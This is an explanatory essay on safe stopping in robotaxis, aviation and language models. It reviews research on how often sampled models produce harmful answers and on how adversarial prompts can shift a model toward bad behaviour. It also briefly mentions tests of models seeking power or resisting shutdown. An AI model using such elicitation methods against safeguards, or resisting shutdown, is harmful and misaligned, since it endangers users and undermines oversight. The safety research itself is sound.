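| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. It is moving at 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
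| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a halt. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest. |

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled. But Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. To stop from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet, a car must decelerate at about half the acceleration of gravity if its brakes act immediately, and somewhat harder if they don't.

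The robotaxi could also have been going more slowly. By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider one. Cruise staff later used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car should have kept track of her through such a crash. Koopman points out that she might just as well have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the robotaxi's lane. A fail-safe planner that had dropped the assumption that she would obey the rules would have had to allow for that and slow down, even without foreseeing that the Nissan would hit her.

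The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second after the impact and could have stayed there. When Cruise published the reports, it confirmed that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. With the correct classification, the car would have made an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map.

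The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone on for 100 feet if its left front wheel had not started to spin against her body. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, but wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

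Pulling over was supposed to reduce risk. In the notation above, the harm it did counts towards $q$, the harm done by stopping. Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone under the car. He suspects Cruise designed the car to clear the lane quickly because people had criticised the company for robotaxis that blocked traffic.

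California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told regulators plainly about the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their collision-detection software. According to the recall notice, a car with the new software would have stayed where it was in this crash, and without the update a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. At the upper end of that estimate, this one fault in one kind of stop is as frequent as all the harm from stopping in the example above.

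### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Two years later, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

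The city asked people to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It now planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews.

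The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but we can't tell from them how serious the failures were, because Waymo didn't say how many requests there were, how many cars got stuck or how long the delays lasted.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has long worked on automated driving, criticised Waymo for where its cars had stopped and how little it said about such incidents. He noted that cars appeared to have halted in junctions and moving lanes, and that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Before Waymo had explained the delays, Smith also suggested that the company might have no good way of sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. A bad queueing system can cause much longer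 delays than a staff shortage alone.

Smith also pointed to a worse case. If the power cut had taken down the mobile phone network too, and Waymo had no other way to reach its cars, no remote worker could have answered any of them.

Waymo's plan to cut the number of confirmation requests would reduce the risk from cars waiting in traffic lanes, but it would presumably also make crossings a little less safe, by an amount that Waymo's account does not quantify. The change is an improvement only if the cars are good enough at dark junctions without help. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they are, although a remote worker had confirmed an unknown share of them.

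### When every car stops for the same reason

The formula for a single car does not account for what the other cars are doing. Adding up its results over a fleet works if the stops are independent and equally harmful, but during a power cut they are neither.

An imaginary fleet of 800 cars has ten remote operators. On a normal day each car sends a request for help once every two hours, and answering each one takes an operator half a minute. The fleet makes 400 requests an hour, which keeps three or four operators busy. Only about one request in 400 has to wait for a free operator, and the chance that 20 or more cars are standing still at a given moment is about one in two billion.

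Now the traffic lights go out, and each car needs help after every 12 minutes of driving. The ten operators can answer at most 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes on average. It drives for 12 of those minutes and stands still for the other 28, so about 560 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

The queue forms only because the cars now need help at the same time. The operators work as fast as before, and each car follows the same policy. To avoid the queue, the company would need at least 32 operators, or cars that could drive for about 40 minutes between requests. Waymo's planned update is meant to lengthen the time between requests.

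Long waits also raise $q$. If the danger of standing in a lane grows in proportion to the time spent there, a 28-minute stop is 56 times as dangerous as a half-minute one. If one stop in a hundred lasted 28 minutes and the rest half a minute, the average harm per stop would be about 55% higher than if all lasted half a minute. This estimate leaves out the harm that many stopped cars do together, such as filling a street so that an ambulance, which can usually get around one stationary car, may not get through.

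### What counts as a safe stop

When a robotaxi can't go on, it tries to reach a state usually called the *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE that defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car may rely on a human to take over when its system reaches its limits, but at levels 4 and 5 the system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition itself.

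Koopman notes that a "minimal risk condition" under J3016 need only be a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it, and that J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard. The kind of stop may also vary with the failure, the road and the system's abilities.

Smith objected to this flexibility in a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, where he proposed two separate terms. The *attainable* condition is the best that a particular car can reach in its present state. The *expected* condition is what a working driving system should reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle.

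If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect driving system can't get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both definitions. If a deer destroys the car's sensors, a stop in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the driving system has still failed, because the car was otherwise sound and could have reached the shoulder.

Smith argues that without this distinction, the definition becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system manages to reach, then every system that can stop reaches it, and nothing separates level 4 from level 3. He would therefore require the car, at a minimum, to stop outside moving traffic unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. He concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

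By this standard, a working car fails if it waits in a lane for a remote answer when a human driver would have continued. Smith wrote that such a system should arguably be labelled level 3. His minimum standard fits the Cruise crash less well, because moving out of the lane is dangerous when somebody may be under the car. A usable rule has to depend on why the car stopped. The car should stay put after a collision and get out of the way otherwise.

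### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. A parallel text lets other countries, such as the United States, write the same requirements into their own laws.

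The regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave too early a date when it reported that the regulation would take effect in about a month.

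The rules require a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports the drafting group's co-chair as explaining that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the system is safe, and reports from cars in service.

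The new texts use the term *mitigated risk condition*. This name is more accurate because it doesn't suggest that the risk is as low as possible, but the requirement is hardly stricter. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the texts set out when a car has to reach the condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The proposed guidance expects the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Its examples of where the car might stop include a parking space, the shoulder and the traffic lane, so a car stuck at a junction where the traffic lights are out could be in a mitigated risk condition.

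Manufacturers have to report when a car needed to reach the condition and failed. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a note on the reporting rules, points out that manufacturers don't have to report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. If these rules had applied to the power cut, the category for failed stops might have missed most of the stranded cars, leaving regulators with no count from which to estimate $q$.

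The rules are stricter about collisions. A letter from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, quotes an early-2026 draft that requires a car to stay still after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. This would have ruled out the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian in 2023, because Cruise's software had detected a collision and was wrong only about its type. The Alliance objects that help may be slow to arrive in many parts of the United States. A car could then block a lane on a fast road for a long time after a minor bump.

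The same draft states that the driving system "shall not cause collisions". Read literally, this requires sure safety, but only from crashes that the car causes, much like the guarantee in fail-safe planning. The Alliance calls this unachievable, since sensors can miss things and other people are unpredictable, and would rather prohibit "unreasonable risk". The difference may be small in practice, because SAE proposed guidance that would require a manufacturer to analyse every collision during its road tests and show that it had dealt with any cause in the driving system.

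Nothing in this material deals directly with hundreds of cars stopping at once. The drafting group has listed remote assistance and connectivity as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Texas and the emergency services

Texas began enforcing new rules for commercial driverless vehicles on 28 May 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the rules to cases in which robotaxis blocked emergency crews. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), a company needs state authorisation, and its cars must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The law defines this as a "stable and stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision, but does not specify where the car should stop.

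The company also has to give the state a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to contact a support specialist who is available whenever the car is operating, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, and how to move or tow it safely. This should help a fire crew that finds one robotaxi in its way. But the law sets no minimum number of specialists, so a company could comply and still have far too few in a power cut.

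The state has limited power to intervene. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) says the department may act on a safety complaint only if a vehicle's operation could result in serious bodily injury. Before it suspends an authorisation on these grounds, it must give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. But it may suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to keep its paperwork up to date. Cities can't step in, because the law forbids them to regulate driverless vehicles.

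### When stopping is not an option

A car at city speed can stop within a few seconds, so its backup systems need to work only that long. A backup system that fails at a constant rate is about a thousand times as likely to fail during an airliner's three-hour diversion to a runway as during the ten seconds a car might need to pull over.

Suppose each engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of them fails is 1 in 5,000. If the nearest runway is then three hours away, the chance that the other engine fails on the way is 3 in 100,000. The chance of losing both engines is therefore about 6 in a billion per flight, or 0.6 in a billion per hour, which is just within the limit for catastrophic failures. If the runway were six hours away, the risk would double and exceed the limit.

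Aviation authorities limit this distance. Without special approval for the airline to go farther, a twin-engine airliner normally has to stay within an hour's flight, on one engine, of a suitable airport. As in fail-safe trajectory planning, the principle is that the crew has a way to end the flight safely from every point on the route.

A shared cause can invalidate this calculation, as it can for redundant control channels. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java, and all four engines failed within minutes. The crew glided out of the cloud, restarted the engines and landed in Jakarta.

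## Language models that sample their words: can a harmful output have probability zero?

In the earlier cases, the randomness came from wind, rough ground, faulty equipment and other drivers. A chatbot is random by design, as its software computes a probability distribution for each piece of text and then samples from it. Developers therefore understand this randomness far better than anyone understands the wind, and they can change it, so it is reasonable to ask whether they could give harmful answers a probability of exactly zero.

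### From scores to words

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, often of 100,000 or more. At each step a neural network reads the prompt and the answer so far and computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the program nearly always draws the top-scoring token, and raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. The program draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

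If the scores are finite and $T$ is positive, every $e^{z_i/T}$ is positive, so every token has a positive probability. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before it. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so the model can produce every string that fits within the length limit.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing the copying of copyrighted text, builds on this fact. It combines a model trained only on permissively licensed text with a riskier one and assumes that both have the same support, as standard softmax models typically do. Its guarantee limits how far the output distribution can diverge from the safer model's, but does not ensure that copying has probability zero.

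Here the state is the text so far, and the safe set contains every text that is not harmful. Because an answer ends after finitely many tokens, almost-sure safety and sure safety are the same, as they were for the drone pushed by coin tosses. The full softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples from it is safe with probability one only if no string within the length limit is harmful.

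### Positive but negligible

This proof shows very little about risk, because a probability above zero can still be negligible. At a temperature of one, a token that scores 20 units below the top token has a probability of at most $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. A string of a hundred such tokens has a probability of at most about $10^{-869}$. A billion queries a second since the Big Bang would total fewer than $10^{27}$, and even that many would almost certainly not produce the string.

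But any particular long answer is improbable, including the harmless ones. If each token of a 300-token answer has a 50% chance, the whole answer has a chance of about $5 \times 10^{-91}$. The risk depends on the sum over all harmful answers to a prompt $x$:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y \text{ harmful}} P(y \mid x).$$

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls this sum, for answers of a given length, the prompt's *harmful reachability*, and argues that it can be non-negligible even when the model's sampled answer is a refusal. A list of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ strings of 100 tokens. If $10^{195}$ of these are harmful answers, each with a probability of $10^{-200}$, their total probability is one in 100,000.

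The number of uses matters just as much. If each query has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in a billion queries is $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^9}$, or 63%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. (They also treat the average number of harmful outputs, which would be one in this example, as if it were the chance of seeing any.)

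### Why training does not produce a zero

Safety training changes the scores but leaves them finite. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe it as reweighting: outputs that were possible before training remain possible afterwards, at a lower probability. One common method rewards good answers and penalises distance from the original model. Its ideal result is

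$$P'(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Suppose harmful answers start with a total probability of 1% and earn a reward 10 units below all the others. With $\beta = 0.5$, training reduces their probability to about 2 in 100 billion. No finite reward reduces it to zero.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best trade-off between reward and distance from the original model, and finds that *best-of-N*, which samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes close to it. The hard part of reaching probability zero is knowing which answers to delete, since deleting them would change the distribution very little. If harmful answers have a total probability of 0.01, deleting them all and rescaling the rest would move the distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the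 usual measure of distance, of $-\ln(1-0.01)$, or about 0.01.

### Ways to get an exact zero

Several common techniques do give some strings a probability of exactly zero.

| Technique | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | at each step, every token except the $k$ most probable |
| Nucleus sampling | at each step, every token outside the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a set total, such as 95% |
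| Greedy decoding | every answer except the one built from the top-scoring token at each step |
| Rounding | tokens whose probability is too small for the computer to store |
| Grammar-constrained decoding | every string that breaks a formal grammar |
| Output filter | every answer that a checking program rejects |

All of them forbid strings, whereas harm usually lies in what a string means to the person who reads it.

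Top-k and nucleus sampling remove tokens because they are unlikely, which is only loosely related to harm. Suppose a refusal begins with one of three tokens that have a total probability of 98%, and a token that opens a harmful answer has 0.1% and ranks eighth. Nucleus sampling at 95% removes the harmful token, but top-k with $k = 10$ keeps it. If a different wording of the request raises that token's probability to 10%, nucleus sampling keeps it too, because the other tokens now total only 90%. Both methods also rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which makes the surviving strings more likely. Nucleus sampling at 95% can multiply the probability of a surviving 100-token string by up to $0.95^{-100}$, or about 169.

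Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, tested top-k sampling directly. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The tree is too large to search completely, but adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. Their program first explores branches that are fairly likely and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. If it chooses branches poorly, the bound is weaker but still valid.

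With $k = 10$, a temperature of one and only about 1,000 generated tokens, the program found a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer of $2 \times 10^{-14}$ for one prompt to Phi-4 and $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for another to Llama 3.2 3B. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answer to either prompt, so it could only place the probability between zero and 26% for the first and between zero and 5% for the second. In one experiment, an unlikely token was consistently among the top ten, and harmful answers followed when the program chose it.

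Nazeri and colleagues used a crude test that counted these answers as harmful if they contained any of three listed terms. As printed, the second half of their algorithm also doesn't remove an answer it has already counted, so it could count that answer again. Recounting could inflate the bounds, but it couldn't turn a zero into a positive number.

### Greedy decoding and rounding

Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so every prompt has one answer, which is harmful with probability zero or one. Angell and colleagues compared greedy decoding with 10,000 samples per prompt on 313 harmful requests, none specially written to get round the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

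| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding makes harm impossible for 308 of the requests and certain for the other five. The last column depends heavily on the accuracy of the program that judged the answers. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the program's error rate is well below that, at least on Olmo's answers.

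Under greedy decoding, repeating a prompt gives the same answer, but rewording it can change the answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none meant to trick the model being tested, and found that the probability of a harmful answer could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but when they sampled answers to the worst rewordings, harmful ones did appear sooner.

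Rounding can produce unintended zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-z}$ rounds to zero once $z$ exceeds about 104, and in the 16-bit format called half precision the limit is about 17. The random-number generator also limits which answers are possible. If a program starts the generator from a fresh 64-bit seed for each answer, and everything else is deterministic, a prompt can lead to at most $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different answers, so almost all of the $10^{500}$ possible strings have probability exactly zero, despite the proof about softmax.

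These zero probabilities affect both harmful and harmless strings. If softmax gives harmful answers a total probability of one in a billion, about 18 billion of the seeds should still produce a harmful answer.

### Grammars and filters

Grammar-constrained decoding sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so the softmax proof no longer applies. This works like the shields for finite-state robots. If a model controls a valve and the grammar allows only settings from 0 to 5, the model can never output a setting of 9, whatever the prompt. This is sure safety, as long as every setting from 0 to 5 is safe in every situation.

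Such a simple rule can rarely exclude every harmful output in ordinary language. A model whose grammar permits only "yes" and "no" can still give a fatal answer if it says "yes" to someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together. Banning particular words still allows paraphrases of them, and a grammar with a free-text field allows any text there.

An output filter can take meaning into account. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) points out that a perfect judge of harm could guarantee safe output regardless of the prompt, because it would check only what the model writes. With an imperfect judge, the chance that a harmful answer gets through is the chance that the model writes one, multiplied by the fraction of harmful answers that the judge misses. If the model writes a harmful answer to one query in 1,000 and the judge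 misses one in 100 of those answers, about 10,000 get through in a billion queries. The probability is zero only if the judge catches every harmful answer that the model can produce.

Dutt and colleagues tested several kinds of filter on a range of current models, gradually increasing the number of queries the filters could use for each answer. The measured rate of harm fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. They take this as evidence of a lasting floor, but the evidence is weak because they scored harm by keywords, which can also appear in harmless answers, and because a finite test can't distinguish a floor from a very slow decline.

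### "Almost surely safe" alignment

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) claim a much stronger result in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, searches among the model's possible answers without changing its weights. They say it generates safe responses "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one", but "almost surely" means with probability exactly one, which is a stronger claim. In the hide-or-run game, for example, the player could win with a probability as close to one as desired, but not with probability one.

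The theory comes from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, who worked on robots and other controlled systems. They give each run a *safety budget* $d$, similar to the damage budget of Castellano and colleagues, and add the remaining budget $b_t$ to the state:

$$b_0 = d, \qquad b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - \ell_t}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the safety cost of step $t$, which is never negative, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. With $\gamma = 1$, the budget falls by the cost of each step. The policy observes the remaining budget and can become more cautious as it shrinks. If the budget falls below zero, the run incurs an infinite penalty.

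If an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, the theorem guarantees that it stays within the budget with probability one. Otherwise, the infinite penalty for overspending would make its expected cost infinite. The same reasoning applies to any policy with a finite expected cost, so the theorem assumes, without proving, that a safe policy exists, and shows how to find the most useful one.

For text, a surely safe policy usually exists. Ji and colleagues treat each token as an action that the search can choose, so the search doesn't have to sample tokens at random from the softmax. A policy that always writes the same short refusal is surely safe if the refusal stays within the budget.

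A computer cannot work with an infinite penalty, so both papers replace it with a large number $n$. A policy may then break the limit with probability $q$ if doing so gains more than about $nq$ elsewhere. In one of Sootla and colleagues' tests, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that broke the limit, but some runs broke it again when $n$ was 10,000 or more, which they attribute to numerical problems. A few runs also still broke the limit on their hardest tasks, in which simulated robots had to reach a goal past unsafe areas.

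InferenceGuard draws 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the model, scores them for helpfulness and safety, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. A separate network, the *critic*, can help by predicting whether the budget will last until the end of the answer. The table shows how often the finished answers stayed within the budget.

| Model | No search | Search | Search with critic | Seconds per answer, before and after |
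|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, without safety training | 29.47% | 88.14% | 91.04% | 1.1 and 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, with safety training | 75.89% | 99.7% | 100% | 1.2 and 39 |

These large improvements didn't make the answers less helpful by the paper's own measure. For Alpaca, the best result from choosing among 500 complete answers with the same safety budget was 65.74%. But 9% of Alpaca's answers still broke the limit, so the algorithm as a whole lacks the property in the theorem.

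One reason is that if no continuation passes, the algorithm tries once more, and after the last attempt it keeps the best-scoring candidates even if they have all failed. Returning a fixed refusal instead would bring the figure to 100% by the judge's standard, if the judge accepts the refusal. Fail-safe trajectory planning uses the same principle, in that the car always has a stopping path that it has already checked.

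Beaver's score of 100% has a different weakness, which is that the same learned cost model guides the search and scores the result, so the score doesn't reveal the cost model's mistakes. Suppose 29% of a language model's answers are safe and accepted by the cost model, and 1% are harmful but also accepted. A search that returns a random accepted answer scores 100%, although one in 30 of the answers it returns is harmful. A search that also selects for helpfulness can do worse. Among 128 independent answers, there is a 72% chance that at least one is harmful but accepted, and if such answers get the highest helpfulness scores, the search will return one whenever the sample contains one.

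The theorem also requires that costs never be negative, because a harmless passage with a negative cost could offset the cost of a harmful one. The average costs in the paper's results are mostly negative, so the scores as reported don't meet this condition.

Even with a perfect judge, a test that found no failures would not show that the failure rate is zero. The dataset has 3,400 test prompts, and Ji and colleagues do not say whether they scored all of them. If they did, the $3/n$ rule would put the failure rate below about 900 per million queries with 95% confidence. The test prompts also came from a fixed dataset, and Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to defeat the method to future work.

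### Forecasting the worst query

Developers can't test a billion queries before a release, so they need to extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A single refusal shows only that the query didn't produce a failure that time, while the elicitation probability measures how likely a failure was.

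Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above $\psi$ falls in a straight line. Extreme value theory, which allows only three basic shapes for the far tail of most distributions, makes this plausible: the straight line corresponds to one of the three, the Gumbel shape. It implies a power law,

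$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c},$$

with constants $C$ and $c$ that they fit to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The left-hand side falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The power law predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

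For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to elicit harmful information. Jones and colleagues forecast the behaviour of four models (two versions of Claude and their base models) from evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries. They checked the forecasts against simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

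| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal model has the same weakness as a Gaussian fitted to everyday gusts, because ordinary queries largely determine its tail. It underestimated the risk from the worst query 72% of the time, while the Gumbel method did so only 34% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

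Its forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average (averaging in powers of ten). Forecasts were more accurate with larger evaluation sets, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

The third row of the table covers deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer in such a deployment can be high even if no single query has a high probability of producing one.

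Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which a computer can calculate without sampling. This measure misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten for the worst query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

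The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off. The queries there were different instructions from developers, and forecasts for the worst instruction were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. The forecasts were less useful for deciding which of two models should write test queries. They identified the better model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference was large. Always making the more common choice would have been right 54% of the time.

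Angell and colleagues estimate each elicitation probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, without fixing the exact words. They change a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the samples are harmful and each has a weight of two in a million, the estimate is one in a million. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's parameters and still depends on a judge to decide which answers are harmful.

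All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their queries in response to the model's answers, and they tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude.

### When users look for the worst prompt

An early theoretical result shows how determined users can make harmful output more likely. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) describe a model's output distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved part with weight $1-\alpha$. A prompt shifts these weights, much as new evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If each sentence of a prompt can multiply the odds of the bad part by about $e^\beta$, those odds can grow exponentially with the prompt's length.

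Their main theorem states that if $\alpha$ is above zero and the two parts are different enough, some prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone, to within $\epsilon$. The length is in sentences. From experiments with Llama models, they suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives between one and seven sentences. An $\alpha$ of $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion, would be negligible if prompts arrived at random, but it offers little protection against someone who can choose the prompt.

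Wolf and colleagues found a similar prompt length in practice with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, although they had to use a separately trained model in place of the bad part, which nobody can extract. They suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory. Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling do not help, because the whole distribution moves towards the bad part. Best-of-N adds only $\ln N/\beta$ to the required length, so if the system chooses the best of 1,000 answers, the attacker needs a prompt about one sentence longer.

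The theorem does not cover a system that can reject every answer. Best-of-N has to return one of its $N$ samples, even if all of them are harmful, but a filter can return a fixed refusal instead. The method in the 2025 paper on real-time safeguards relies on this option, and it checks the output while ignoring the prompt. An attacker has to find an answer that the judge misses, and the theorem does not address how hard that is.

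An engineer can't limit the wind's speed, but a developer can limit a language model's randomness by lowering the temperature, truncating the distribution or turning sampling off. Unlike wind acting on a drone, however, users can deliberately look for weak points. A user who gets a refusal can ask again, and if each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Once somebody finds a prompt that works reliably, others can use it on every copy of the model, much as one software fault can affect a whole fleet of robotaxis. Prompts therefore resemble the adversary in the worst-case method of Bertsekas and Rhodes more than they resemble gusts.

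The main uncertainty with a language model is which texts are harmful, because nobody has an exact description of them. The distribution of the next token is known, because the software computes it at every step. With the drone, the positions of the walls were known and the distribution of the gusts was hard to find.
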